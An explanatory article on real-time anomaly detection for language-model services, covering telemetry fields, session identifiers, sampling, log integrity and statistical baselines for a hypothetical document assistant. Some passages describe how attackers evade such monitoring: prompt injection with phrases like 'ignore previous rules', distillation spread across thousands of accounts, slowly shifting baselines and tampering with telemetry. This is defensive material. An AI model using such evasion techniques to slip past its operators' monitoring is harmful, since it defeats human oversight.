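# Real-time anomaly detection on the requests, retrievals and outputs of language-model systems

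## What is monitored, and what counts as anomalous behaviour

Real-time anomaly detection monitors a computer system while it runs. Software collects records of the system's activity, compares them with a statistical description of normal activity, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. The method is much older than the chatbots and assistants engineers now apply it to. In *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005) trace it back at least to Denning's statistical model from the 1980s.

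A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A service built around one usually also takes in questions, searches for documents that might help, passes them to the model and returns the answer. Any of these steps can fail or attract an attacker. Nobody can read hundreds of requests a minute, so the operator relies on the system's records. The operator can usually tell from them that something has changed, but much less often why.

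### One question through a document assistant

The worked examples all use an invented document assistant, to which customers upload documents that their staff then ask questions about. It handles 100,000 sessions a day, where a session is a series of requests that share an identifier and are treated as one unit of behaviour. Each session has three requests, and each request triggers one retrieval (a search of the document store), so the assistant receives 300,000 requests a day, or about 208 a minute on average. In 100 of the daily sessions, the user is hostile and wants, for example, to copy documents in bulk or get around the model's safeguards. The operator of a real service would not know how many sessions are hostile, but the examples fix the number so that a detector's results can be checked against the truth.

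Suppose an employee of one customer asks how much notice a tenant must give. The assistant turns the question into a search query, either keywords or a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. The document store returns a few passages from leases. The assistant adds the passages to the question and sends both to the model, which writes the answer.

| Step | What happens | Record the step typically leaves |
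|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question arrives | Time, account, session identifier, length |
| Retrieval query | The assistant searches the store | Start and end time, success or error |
| Documents returned | The store sends back passages | Number of passages, their identifiers, a score for how well each fits |
| Model call | The model receives question and passages | Model name, tokens in, tokens out, duration |
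| Output | The answer goes to the employee | Length, reason for stopping, sometimes the probability of each token |

The operator may or may not keep the text of the question and answer. Most of the other entries are numbers and labels, and a detector can find many anomalies from those alone.

Engineers call such records telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from an open project that supplies tools for collecting them, distinguishes logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message from one component, such as a note that a search failed at 10:42. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as requests per minute. A trace follows a single request through all the components that handle it, and consists of spans, each of which records one timed operation. In the tenant example one span covers the whole request from question to answer, and the search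 and the model call have spans of their own underneath it. (Common standards fix what many of these fields contain.)

Metrics, logs and traces show different things when a search returns nothing and the model still answers fluently from what it learned in training. The metric for completed requests looks normal. A log entry may record the empty search, but according to OpenTelemetry, logs usually lack context such as where a call came from. Only the trace connects the empty search to the confident answer that followed.

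### Behaviour, signatures, content and activations

Computer security faced this problem long before language models did, and most of the vocabulary comes from intrusion detection, the automated search for attacks on computers and networks. Debar, Dacier and Wespi's *Towards a Taxonomy of Intrusion-Detection Systems* divides the field into knowledge-based methods, which look for known attacks and accept everything else, and behaviour-based methods, which model normal activity and flag departures from it as suspect. Anomaly detection is another name for the behaviour-based approach.

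A description of a known attack is better known as a signature. The standard account is the 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is still current, since NIST retired its 2012 draft revision. The guide gives the example of a signature for an infected e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe", which no longer matches if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". A rule that blocks a known jailbreak phrase (wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) has the same weakness, because the attacker can reword the phrase. But a signature alarm is easy to act on, because the analyst knows at once which attack it refers to. Debar and colleagues credit knowledge-based methods with the potential for very low false-alarm rates for much the same reason.

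Simple text matching checks each request without reference to earlier ones, so it misses an attack spread over several events when no single event reveals it. NIST also attributes this limit to signature matching in general, but some signatures do cover several events. Debar and colleagues describe one that fires on a run of failed logins within a minute. The main difference between a signature and a baseline is that a signature describes an attack somebody has already studied, while a baseline is a statistical description of normal values drawn from the system's own past.

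The guide describes a training period of days or sometimes weeks, during which the detector learns what is normal. A job that runs once a month may fall outside that period and trigger an alarm the first time it appears. It is worse if attacks take place during training, because the detector then learns them as normal. The document assistant has 100 hostile sessions every day, and nobody has labelled them, so any baseline built from its records will contain them.

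A content classifier judges the text of a single prompt or answer, such as whether the user wants malware or whether the answer gives away a password. Developers train it on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text, and it is often a language model itself. It can catch dangerous requests that counts and timings would not reveal, such as a single polite request sent at an ordinary hour from an ordinary account.

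A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes began as a way to diagnose what information a model's internal states hold and later became safety monitors. It cites work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. A probe can therefore detect something in the model's processing before it appears in the answer. It also adds very little computation, because the model has already done most of the work. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) estimates that a probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a separate language model acting as monitor. This evidence is limited, since the tests used single chat-style prompts, and the paper calls any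 extension to tool use or longer conversations a conjecture. Operators who rent a model through another company's interface also don't normally get its activations, which they would need to run a probe.

Anomaly detection covers patterns that appear only in aggregate, such as pace, repetition, an odd order of steps, or many accounts acting together. It doesn't need a list of attacks, and it often doesn't need the text. It catches breakdowns as readily as intrusions, which a list of attacks will not do. The overhead can be small. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with software tools. It reports a median of 674 microseconds to collect the telemetry for each step.

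### Attack, fault or novelty

An anomaly alarm means that a measurement is far from its baseline, which can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. Lakhina and colleagues found that anomalies in network traffic included abuse, equipment failures, unusual customer behaviour and previously unseen kinds of events.

Most alarms on the document assistant have one of three causes. The first is an attack, such as one account copying every contract in the store. The second is a fault, such as an update that damages the search index, so that retrievals start to come back empty. The third is harmless but unusual use, such as a customer's auditors asking ten times as many questions as the staff usually do. The operator should block the account in the first case, repair the index in the second, and leave the auditors alone in the third, perhaps after adjusting the baseline for that customer.

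Faults can also occur in the monitoring itself. *A Signal Analysis of Network Traffic Anomalies* (Barford, Kline and colleagues, 2002) studied six months of measurements from the border router of a large university and classed measurement failures separately from outages, attacks and flash crowds (sudden rushes of legitimate visitors). For example, if the assistant's logging software starts to write every record twice, the dashboard will show 416 requests a minute while the service handles its usual 208.

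### An attack that looks normal

Defining an anomaly as a departure from normal behaviour may miss a careful attacker, who will behave normally. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case close to this. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accuses three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of doing so without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. The typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. No signature would list such a prompt, and a content classifier would be unlikely to flag it.

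According to Anthropic, the pattern across accounts revealed the campaigns. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow capability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their traffic. The group's behaviour was anomalous even though each prompt was normal and many of the accounts may have been too, so the definition still holds if the operator measures behaviour at the right level.

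This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, and the company gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for its tools. Much of the attribution relied on network addresses, request metadata and observations from industry partners, rather than on anomaly scores alone. The attackers also adapted, with the resellers who supplied access mixing distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

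The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of group. Lakhina and colleagues show a port scan, in which an attacker tries a machine's entry points one after another, that barely changes the number of bytes or packets but clearly changes how the packets are spread across entry points. The document assistant's 100 hostile sessions would not show up in a chart of total traffic either, because they produce only 300 requests a day, about one every five minutes, in a stream of 208 a minute.

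An attacker can also exploit detectors that continually update their baseline to keep up with legitimate change. NIST warns that an attacker who increases activity slowly enough can shift the baseline to include it. This definition of anomalous behaviour therefore fails against a patient attacker who knows how such detectors work.

### A launch that looks like an attack

A surge in requests may come from real customers rather than an attacker. Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich (2002), in *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks*, compared surges of genuine visitors to websites with denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker tries to make a service unusable, often by flooding it with requests. They write that the two differ in legitimacy, which a machine cannot measure. It has to use differences in behaviour instead.

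OpenAI's outage of 8 November 2023 shows how long it can take to tell whether a surge in traffic is an attack or real use. ChatGPT and the developer API failed repeatedly, days after the company had presented new features at a developer conference. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), engineers were investigating at 12:03 and had put a fix in place by 12:41. It was 19:49 before the company attributed the outages to abnormal traffic "reflective of a DDoS attack", a flood of requests from many machines at once. Meanwhile, according to The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman was saying that use of the new features far exceeded expectations. Both explanations may well have been true. The Stack, a technology news site, also reports secondhand that when ChatGPT first launched, OpenAI's engineers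 mistook the rush of real users for an attack.

When traffic volume alone can't distinguish a genuine surge from an attack, a second measurement sometimes can. Jung and colleagues grouped visitors by network and measured what share of the networks had visited the site before. The shares were 42.7% and 82.9% in two genuine surges, and ranged from zero to 14.3% in four attacks by a computer worm. These are only six events from around 2000, and the test is weaker if a launch draws mostly first-time customers or if the attacker already holds established accounts.

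If the surge turns out to be a successful launch, the alarm was still right by the definition, because traffic did depart from normal. It was also useful to the engineers who must find more computing capacity, but it was a false alarm for a security team looking for attacks. An operator therefore has to decide what counts as bad before measuring how well a detector works.

### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

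Once the operator has decided, three measures describe the detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of bad units that raise an alarm. For the document assistant, with hostile sessions as the target, this is the share of the day's 100 hostile sessions that the detector caught. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy units that raise an alarm, here the share of the 99,900 honest sessions. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It affects analysts most directly, because it determines how much of their working day they spend on honest customers.

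People easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, but the two can differ greatly. Honest sessions outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1 in the document assistant, so even if a detector catches nearly every attack and disturbs only a small fraction of honest users, most of its alarms can still be false. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) notes that Stefan Axelsson, whose 2000 paper made this problem well known in intrusion detection, used "false-alarm rate" in the sense given here. Erbacher also notes that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low the rate has to be.

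## The record: timestamps, session tags and what each event carries

All three measures count sessions, so the operator needs to know which requests belong together and when each one happened. A detector can use only the fields that the assistant's software recorded at the time, and no statistical method can later recover a missing field, such as the account behind a request.

### What the conventions ask software to record

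Suppliers of monitoring tools used to describe the same model call in different terms. OpenTelemetry now publishes a shared vocabulary, called semantic conventions. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a model call and grades each as required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. Software includes an opt-in field only if the operator switches it on. The main fields look like this for the question about a tenant's notice period.

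| Field | Grade | Value for the tenant question |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Required | `chat` |
| Requested model | Required if available | `model-a` |
| Responding model | Recommended | `model-a-0826` |
| Input tokens | Recommended | 2,150 |
| Output tokens | Recommended | 180 |
| Finish reason | Recommended | `stop` |
| Error type | Required if the call failed | absent |
| Conversation identifier | Required if available | `conv-7f31` |

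The operation field separates model calls from searches, tool use and other steps. Two more fields record the requested model and the responding model, because an application often requests a model by its general name and the provider answers with a particular dated version. If the provider changes that version, answers may become longer for every customer at once, and an engineer can find the cause in a minute or two by checking the responding model.

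The input count covers everything the model received, including text that the provider had cached from earlier calls. The employee typed about a dozen tokens. The other 2,138 are the assistant's standing instructions and five passages from leases, so input tokens may jump because a search component has begun to return longer passages, even if what users type hasn't changed. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database vendor, says that software should omit a count it can't obtain efficiently rather than guess. A detector should therefore not treat a missing count as zero.

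A finish reason of `stop` normally means the model finished its answer, while `length` means it reached the token limit. The error type is a short label, such as `timeout` or `500`, that appears only on failed calls, so the detector has to divide by all calls, including those without the field, to get an error rate.

The conversation identifier is the most important field for sessions, but it is often missing. Software fills it in when one is readily available, for example because the provider stores the conversation on its own servers. An application that manages its own conversation history needs custom code to add it. The document assistant manages its own history, so it has session tags only because its engineers added them. The table for model calls has no field for the user, the API key (the secret string a program uses to identify itself), the account or the organisation.

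Each retrieval has its own span, which records the operation, the data source, the error type and a top-k setting, which in a search is normally the number of results requested. The query text and the list of returned documents, with an identifier and relevance score for each, are recorded only if the operator opts in. The span has no separate field for the number of results returned, so by default a search that finds nothing and ends without an error looks like a success. To detect an empty result, the operator has to turn on the document list or add a count. The span also lacks a conversation identifier.

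### An unfinished standard

These names may still change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions, in June, moved all the generative-AI definitions to a separate repository so that the group responsible for them can work at its own pace. The new repository was still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October mention no release either, but they are brief and could have left one out.

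According to Greptime, version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. OpenTelemetry tells suppliers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the old fields unless the operator opts in to the new ones. Two components of one assistant can therefore record the same kind of call under different names. Groves (2026), a Datadog engineer, described in a conference talk teams that believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format but were sending older or non-standard data.

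This inconsistency can cause false alarms in anomaly detection. A chart that counts calls by the new field name will show zero for a component that still uses the old one, and a detector may flag that as an extreme drop from baseline. An operator who records the version of the conventions along with the data can quickly rule out a naming mismatch.

### The tenant question as a linked trace

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines an `invoke_agent` span that covers the whole request and has fields for the conversation and the data source. An ordinary web-request span would also work if the engineers added those two fields.

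| Span | Parent | Start | End | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent document-assistant` | none | 10:41:58.200 | 10:42:03.900 | conversation `conv-7f31`, source `leases-114` |
| `retrieval leases-114` | `invoke_agent` | 10:41:58.250 | 10:41:58.430 | top-k 5, no error |
| `chat model-a` | `invoke_agent` | 10:41:58.450 | 10:42:03.880 | 2,150 tokens in, 180 out, `stop` |

All three spans carry the same trace identifier, and the lower two also carry the identifier of their respective parents. An engineer can see from the trace that the search took 180 milliseconds and the model took nearly all the rest. When the employee asks two more questions, the assistant produces two more traces, each with its own trace identifier. Only the conversation identifier connects the three traces, and detectors that look for odd sequences across a session depend on it.

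A trace also has gaps wherever nobody installed recording software. Many companies send all their model calls through a gateway, a program that forwards them to the provider. Wang points out that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. The document assistant's gateway would record the `chat` span but not the search.

### Event time and arrival time

Software stores the start and end of each span as a count of nanoseconds in universal time, so time zones and summer time cause no trouble. But even the simplest signal, the number of requests in a minute, can be wrong for several other reasons. In the examples below, the true figure is the usual 208 unless stated otherwise.

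Event time is when something happened, and arrival time is when its record reached the detector. The two differ because software usually sends records in batches and holds them back when a connection fails. If the connection to the monitoring system drops for three minutes, a detector that counts by arrival time counts no requests for those three minutes, then 832 in the next minute, when the delayed requests arrive along with the current ones. It falsely reports an outage followed by a burst.

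Counting by event time assigns each request to the minute in which it happened, but the detector then needs a cut-off for late records. Suppose it closes each minute's count ten seconds after the minute ends, and 5% of records normally arrive later than that. It counts 198 requests instead of 208, which does little harm because the baseline is missing the same 5%. The error matters more when lateness rises with load. If a real burst of 300 requests a minute slows the monitoring system so much that 30% of records miss the cut-off, the detector counts only 210 and misses the burst.

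A longer wait would catch those records but delay every alarm. One compromise is to use a provisional count immediately and revise it as late records arrive. The share of late records is also worth monitoring as a separate signal.

### Clocks that disagree

Computers' clocks differ slightly, and engineers call the difference clock skew. Suppose four machines each handle 52 of the assistant's requests a minute, and one machine's clock is 20 seconds ahead. The total count per minute hardly changes, because the clock error moves about as many requests into each minute as out of it.

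Correcting a large clock error in one step can do more damage than the error did. If a machine's clock is two minutes fast and somebody sets it back, the clock runs through the same two minutes twice, and each of those minutes then shows 260 requests. Setting a slow clock forward by two minutes leaves two minutes with 156 requests each. Time-synchronisation software can avoid both problems by speeding up or slowing down the clock until it agrees with the others.

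Small clock skews have little effect on counts but can change the recorded order of events. In the trace above, the model call began 20 milliseconds after the search ended. If the machine making that call had a clock 300 milliseconds behind, the record would show the call starting at 10:41:58.150, before both the search and the request. The durations would still be right, because each machine measures them on its own clock, and the two lower spans would still link correctly to their parent. But a detector can use only the timestamps to determine whether the search or the model call came first.

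### Streamed answers

The assistant streams its answers, sending words to the employee as the model produces them. The tenant question started at 10:41:58 and ended at 10:42:03, so it falls in the 10:41 minute when counted by start time and the 10:42 minute when counted by end time. The two methods give the same totals as long as everything runs steadily.

Suppose the model then slows down so that every answer takes a minute longer. People keep asking 208 questions a minute, but almost no answers finish for about a minute. Counting requests by end time makes this fault in the model look like a collapse in demand. Tracing software also normally sends a span only after it ends, so a request that hangs forever may leave no span.

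Token counts are also recorded only when an answer ends, so an answer of 12,000 tokens that took four minutes to stream adds all of them to the last minute and none to the three before. For detecting bursts, a plain counter that goes up by one when each request comes in is more dependable than any count of finished spans. The spans can then help explain what the counter shows. Wang notes that the current conventions include the time to the first piece of an answer and the time for each later piece, which would help distinguish a model that is slow to start from one that is slow throughout.

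### Which identifier makes a session

The worked examples treat each conversation as a session, but an operator can group requests in other ways, and the grouping determines which attacks are detectable.

| Unit | What it joins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The requests in one thread | A user can start a new thread at any time |
| User | One person's conversations | The operator has to know who the person is |
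| API key | Everything one program sends | One key may serve thousands of people |
| Account | The keys and users under one registration | One person may register many times |
| Organisation | All the accounts of one customer | One hostile employee disappears in the total |

Some systems have no conversation identifier, so their operators often start a new session after a gap, say 30 minutes without a request. This rule is easy to apply, but an attacker who waits 31 minutes between requests starts a new session with each one. Conversations are also short, and three requests provide very little data for estimating a rate, so a detector of unusual pace needs a unit larger than the conversation.

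Counting requests by API key can hide one user's unusual behavior when many people share the key. Suppose one of the document assistant's customers resells access to 2,000 people through a single key. Each person sends 15 requests a day, so the key carries 30,000 requests, a tenth of the assistant's traffic. One of them then starts copying documents and sends 150 requests in a day. That is ten times the user's normal rate, but it raises the key's total only to 30,135, an increase of less than half a percent that no sensible threshold would catch. The key may also raise alarms for harmless reasons, because it is far busier than ordinary customers' keys. If the operator blocks it, 1,999 honest users lose their service.

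The attacker can also do the opposite and spread the work across accounts, for example by opening 50 accounts and sending three requests from each. Each account then sends a fifth of what an ordinary user sends, so per-user and per-account baselines miss the activity. Organisation tags don't help if the attacker registers each account under a different business. The operator has to link the accounts through something they share, such as a payment card, a network address or the timing of their requests. Anthropic relied on clues of this kind when it investigated the distillation campaigns. These links can be wrong. An office may share one network address, so a rule based on addresses can treat 50 innocent colleagues as one suspicious user.

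None of the five units suits every purpose, so the practical approach is to record as many tags as possible and compute signals at several levels. This takes some engineering because every span and log entry needs the tags. Datadog describes context-scoped attributes, a recent addition to the OpenTelemetry specification that would let a program attach a tag once and have all records made in that context inherit it. Software libraries still have to adopt the feature.

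The "cardinality guardian", another component in the same news digest, could interfere with session tags. It strips a label from a metric when the label's number of distinct values spikes, but keeps the total. This is a sensible way to control cost, because metrics become expensive when a label takes very many values, as user identifiers do. But a wave of newly opened accounts also causes such a spike, so the guardian could remove the user label just when an investigator needs it. Per-user counts are safer in traces or logs.

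### Identifiers for the model provider

The model provider has the reseller's problem on a larger scale. It may see the document assistant's 300,000 daily requests under a single API key, without seeing the 100,000 sessions they came from. To help the provider tell the application's end users apart, the application can attach a label called a safety identifier to each call. OpenAI's API has a field for this, and its developer documentation recommends hashing the username or email address first, so that OpenAI receives a stable code instead of a name. Google's per-user safety identifier labels are due in November 2026.

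With user identifiers, the provider can act against one user without affecting the rest of the application, but it depends on the application to assign them honestly. A reseller that profits from abuse could give each request a new identifier, or spread one customer's traffic over hundreds of them.

### From threats to logged evidence

The conventions describe what software can record, but not which records would help against which attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to supply that link in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. They argue that all sizeable software has defects, and that a language model's behaviour varies too much for the mathematical guarantees engineers can sometimes give for ordinary programs. They conclude that operators should expect some attacks and failures to get through testing and filters, and should monitor the whole application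 after release, much as corporate security teams already monitor laptops and servers. They call the lack of such monitoring, more than any shortfall in the models' abilities, the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment.

They divide a typical application into eight stages. The user submits a prompt (1). The client program, which coordinates the work, looks up which tools are available (2) and sends a combined prompt to the model (3). The model may draw on document stores or memory (a side stage, 3\*), then returns an intermediate response and a plan for using tools (4). The client runs the tools and collects the results (5), assembles a final prompt (6), obtains the final response (7) and delivers it to the user (8). Stages 3 to 5 can repeat. Applications may use only some of the stages, and the tenant question needs no tools beyond the search.

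Zhang and colleagues list fourteen categories of threat, based on a forthcoming technical reference from Singapore. They leave out attacks during training and ordinary software vulnerabilities.

| Threat category | One way it can arise |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in a retrieved document |
| Adversarial inputs | Invisible characters inside a forbidden word |
| Response manipulation | Gradual drift over a chain of prompts |
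| Denial of service or unbounded loops | Oversized requests, storms of tool calls |
| Live data poisoning | Poisoned content, tampering with telemetry |
| Live model poisoning | A compromised model update |
| Sensitive data leakage | A search that ignores access rights |
| Cross-context disclosure | A cache or memory that mixes up users |
| Memorisation leakage | Confidence values that give away too much |
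| Deployment model theft | Distillation through the API |
| Watermark removal and fingerprint evasion | Paraphrasing the model's output |
| Model drift | A lasting change in what users ask |
| Misinformation | Answers that rest on untrusted sources |
| Application misuse | Repeated attempts to get past a refusal |

For each threat, they identify the routes an attack can take, the records that would reveal each route and the stages at which to collect them. Prompt injection, in which untrusted text gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions, has three routes. If the instructions are in the user's prompt, the raw text may show phrases such as "ignore previous rules" or marks that imitate the end of a document. If they are in retrieved documents, the operator needs the documents' identifiers, origin and content. If they are in a tool's output, the operator can check whether the output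 has the expected fields and lengths, whether it contains instructions where there should only be data, and whether it sits at the end of the prompt, where the model is more likely to obey it.

The evidence for adversarial inputs is more numerical. Text full of invisible characters splits into unusually many tokens, which raises the ratio of tokens to characters. Software can also compare the raw text with a cleaned version and record how much they differ. For requests with a disguised purpose, such as a question about burglary presented as research for a novel, the authors suggest converting the request into an embedding, the list of numbers used to search by meaning, and measuring its distance from the embeddings of past harmless requests.

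This position paper proposes what to log, but does not measure how many attacks a detector would catch with those logs or how many honest users it would disturb. By the distance measure, an auditor with an unusual question and a burglar with a cover story may both be far from everyday requests, and the paper does not establish how often a detector would confuse them. The list is still useful for finding gaps in existing logs. For example, an operator who keeps only the default OpenTelemetry fields has neither the raw prompts nor the document identifiers, and so lacks most of the evidence of prompt injection.

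### Sampling and rare events

Traces take up space, so many operators keep only a sample. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace. For a model call, OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, requested model, and server address and port as the fields that should be available at that point. The decision can't take into account the error type, finish reason or output count, because they don't exist yet.

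Suppose the document assistant keeps a random 1% of its traces. It stores 3,000 a day, which is plenty for estimating how long searches take, but it keeps only about three of the 300 hostile requests. The chance that it keeps any request from a given hostile session is about 3%, and the chance that it keeps all three is one in a million, so a detector that reads whole sessions cannot work from this sample.

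The operator can instead sample by session, for example by keeping every trace whose conversation identifier falls in a fixed 1% of possible values. This preserves complete sessions, but the sample includes only one hostile session a day on average, and none on about 37% of days.

Tail sampling waits until a trace is complete and then applies rules, such as keeping every trace with an error and 1% of the others. These rules discard most of a careful attacker's requests, which look innocuous and succeed. They also distort any rate calculated from the stored traces. If 1% of 300,000 requests fail, the sample contains all 3,000 failures and 2,970 of the 297,000 successes, so about half of all requests appear to fail. The remedy is to run the counters and detectors on the full stream and sample only what goes into storage afterwards.

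### Prompt text, hashing and redaction

The text of prompts, answers and search queries is the most revealing evidence and also the most private. OpenTelemetry makes recording it opt-in and warns that prompts and answers are likely to contain personal data. Greptime describes three options. The operator can record no text, or put it in the span, where anyone with access to the traces can read it. The third option is to keep the text in a separate store, with its own access rules and deletion dates, and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend the separate store for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

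A detector often doesn't need to store the text. It can compute measures such as the ratio of tokens to characters or the number of invisible characters as each prompt passes through, and store only the results. Without the text, though, nobody can later compute new measures for those prompts.

Hashing turns a value into a fixed-length code, and the same value always gives the same code, so requests can still be grouped by a hashed user name. A plain hash of an e-mail address protects very little, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays safe. If the operator changes the key every month, old records become harder to link to people, but each user's baseline has to be rebuilt. Under European data-protection law, codes that the operator can still link to a person remain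 personal data.

Hashing works badly on prompts because changing one letter produces an unrelated code. It finds exact repeats but would miss the variations on a single prompt that revealed the distillation campaigns. Redaction, which means removing sensitive parts of a text, keeps more of the meaning. It works well on details in a fixed format, such as card numbers, and less well on a sentence that identifies somebody by their job and illness. It is best done before the records leave the assistant's own machines. Some gateways have a cruder control. Wang describes a TrueFoundry setting that drops request and response text from exported traces but keeps token counts, timings and model names.

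### Protecting the log

An intruder who can change the log can remove the evidence or poison the baseline. Zhang and colleagues list telemetry tampering as a route of attack. The basic defence is to send records quickly to a separate system where the assistant can add records but not edit or delete them. Someone who takes over the assistant can then still falsify new records but can't change those already sent.

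A hash chain makes later changes to records visible. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old record breaks every link that follows. Because an intruder with full control could recompute the whole chain, the operator also has to regularly store the latest hash somewhere else. The chain proves that nobody changed the records after writing them, but not that they were true or that the software recorded everything.

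Removing a record to meet the duty to delete personal data would also break such a chain. If the prompt text is kept in the separate text store and the chain contains only a keyed hash of each prompt, the operator can delete the text and leave the chain intact.

Attackers can also target the software that collects telemetry. Datadog reports a batch of issues, filed in June 2026, about resource exhaustion, memory amplification and injection in components that receive or export OpenTelemetry data. An attacker who overloads the collector can keep records from reaching the detector without altering any of them, so a sudden stop in telemetry warrants a separate alarm.

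### How long to keep it

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

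These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A tool that answers questions about leases would probably fall outside both groups, but it could fall into the first if a customer used it to sort job applications.

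Six months of records do not take up much storage without the text. At three spans per request, the document assistant produces 900,000 spans a day, or about 165 million in six months, which take up about 165 gigabytes at a kilobyte each. Prompts and retrieved passages would multiply that several times, and European data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. An operator can keep the numerical fields long enough to cover monthly and seasonal patterns and delete the text much sooner, once investigators have had time to read what they need.

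## Baselines: how normal behaviour is modelled and when an alarm fires

The operator builds baselines from the numerical fields it keeps. Each baseline needs at least a typical value for its signal and a measure of how much the signal normally varies. A detector uses these two numbers to calculate an anomaly score for each new observation, then compares the score with a threshold.

### Distance from the average

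The simplest anomaly score is the z-score. It is the difference between an observation x and the average μ of past observations, divided by their standard deviation σ, a measure of their spread.

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose the document assistant's requests per minute have an average of 208 and a standard deviation of 20 (real request counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts). A minute with 300 requests is 92 above the average, so its z-score is 92/20, or 4.6. Many detectors use the three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when z is above 3 or below −3, here meaning more than 268 requests or fewer than 148. If the counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 0.27% of healthy minutes fall outside these limits, causing about four false alarms a day.

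Outliers can distort both the average and the standard deviation. For example, nine one-minute counts of 190, 196, 201, 205, 208, 211, 215, 220 and 832 have an average of 275 and a standard deviation of 209. The last count is a burst of delayed records after a connection failure. Because the burst inflates the standard deviation, its z-score is only 2.7, too low to raise an alarm under the three-sigma rule. When a detector calculates z-scores from the same n values that it tests, none of them can exceed (n − 1)/√n, so the three-sigma rule can't fire with fewer than eleven values.

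A more robust version uses the median (the middle value) and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that middle value.

robust z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. In the example, the median is 208 and the MAD is 7, so the burst scores about 60. If the last count were eight million instead of 832, neither the median nor the MAD would change, because both depend on the order of the values, not on the size of the extreme ones. Changing fewer than half of the values cannot move either one arbitrarily far.

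This resistance makes the estimates somewhat less precise. On clean, normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more observations than the average to locate the centre equally well, and the MAD needs nearly three times as many as the standard deviation to measure the spread equally well. The MAD is also zero whenever more than half the values are identical. If a small customer has no empty searches in most minutes, a single empty search would get an infinite score unless the operator sets a minimum for the divisor.

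### Recent values and the hour of the week

Traffic changes over time, so a baseline should usually give recent data more weight. An exponentially weighted moving average does this in one line of arithmetic, using a weighting parameter λ between 0 and 1.

mₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)mₜ₋₁

In an exponentially weighted moving average, the newest observation has weight λ, and each earlier observation has 1 − λ times the weight of the one after it. The software has to store only one number per signal, which matters when there are thousands of customers. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* credits the method to Roberts in 1959, under the name "geometric moving average". SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives the rule λ = 2/(w + 1) for choosing λ to resemble a plain moving average of the last w points. With one point per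 minute, a λ of 0.2 corresponds to nine minutes of data, and a λ of 0.01 to 199 minutes.

A detector can compare each new observation with the moving average, or compare the moving average itself with a fixed baseline. The second method suits small, lasting changes because averaging removes much of the noise. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the moving average settles at a third of that of single-minute counts, so its three-sigma limits lie 20 requests either side of the baseline of 208. A lasting rise of 30 requests a minute would stay well inside the limits for single minutes, but it would push the moving average past 228 in the fifth minute.

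A moving average doesn't account for the time of day or the day of the week. The examples so far have used an average of 208 requests a minute for every hour, but a service for offices would be much busier in working hours. Suppose it handles 400 requests a minute on Tuesday mornings and 15 at 3 a.m. on Sundays. If 160 requests arrived in a minute then, they would be more than ten times the normal number but still below the overall average. A seasonal baseline solves this by keeping a separate average and spread for each of the 168 hours of the week.

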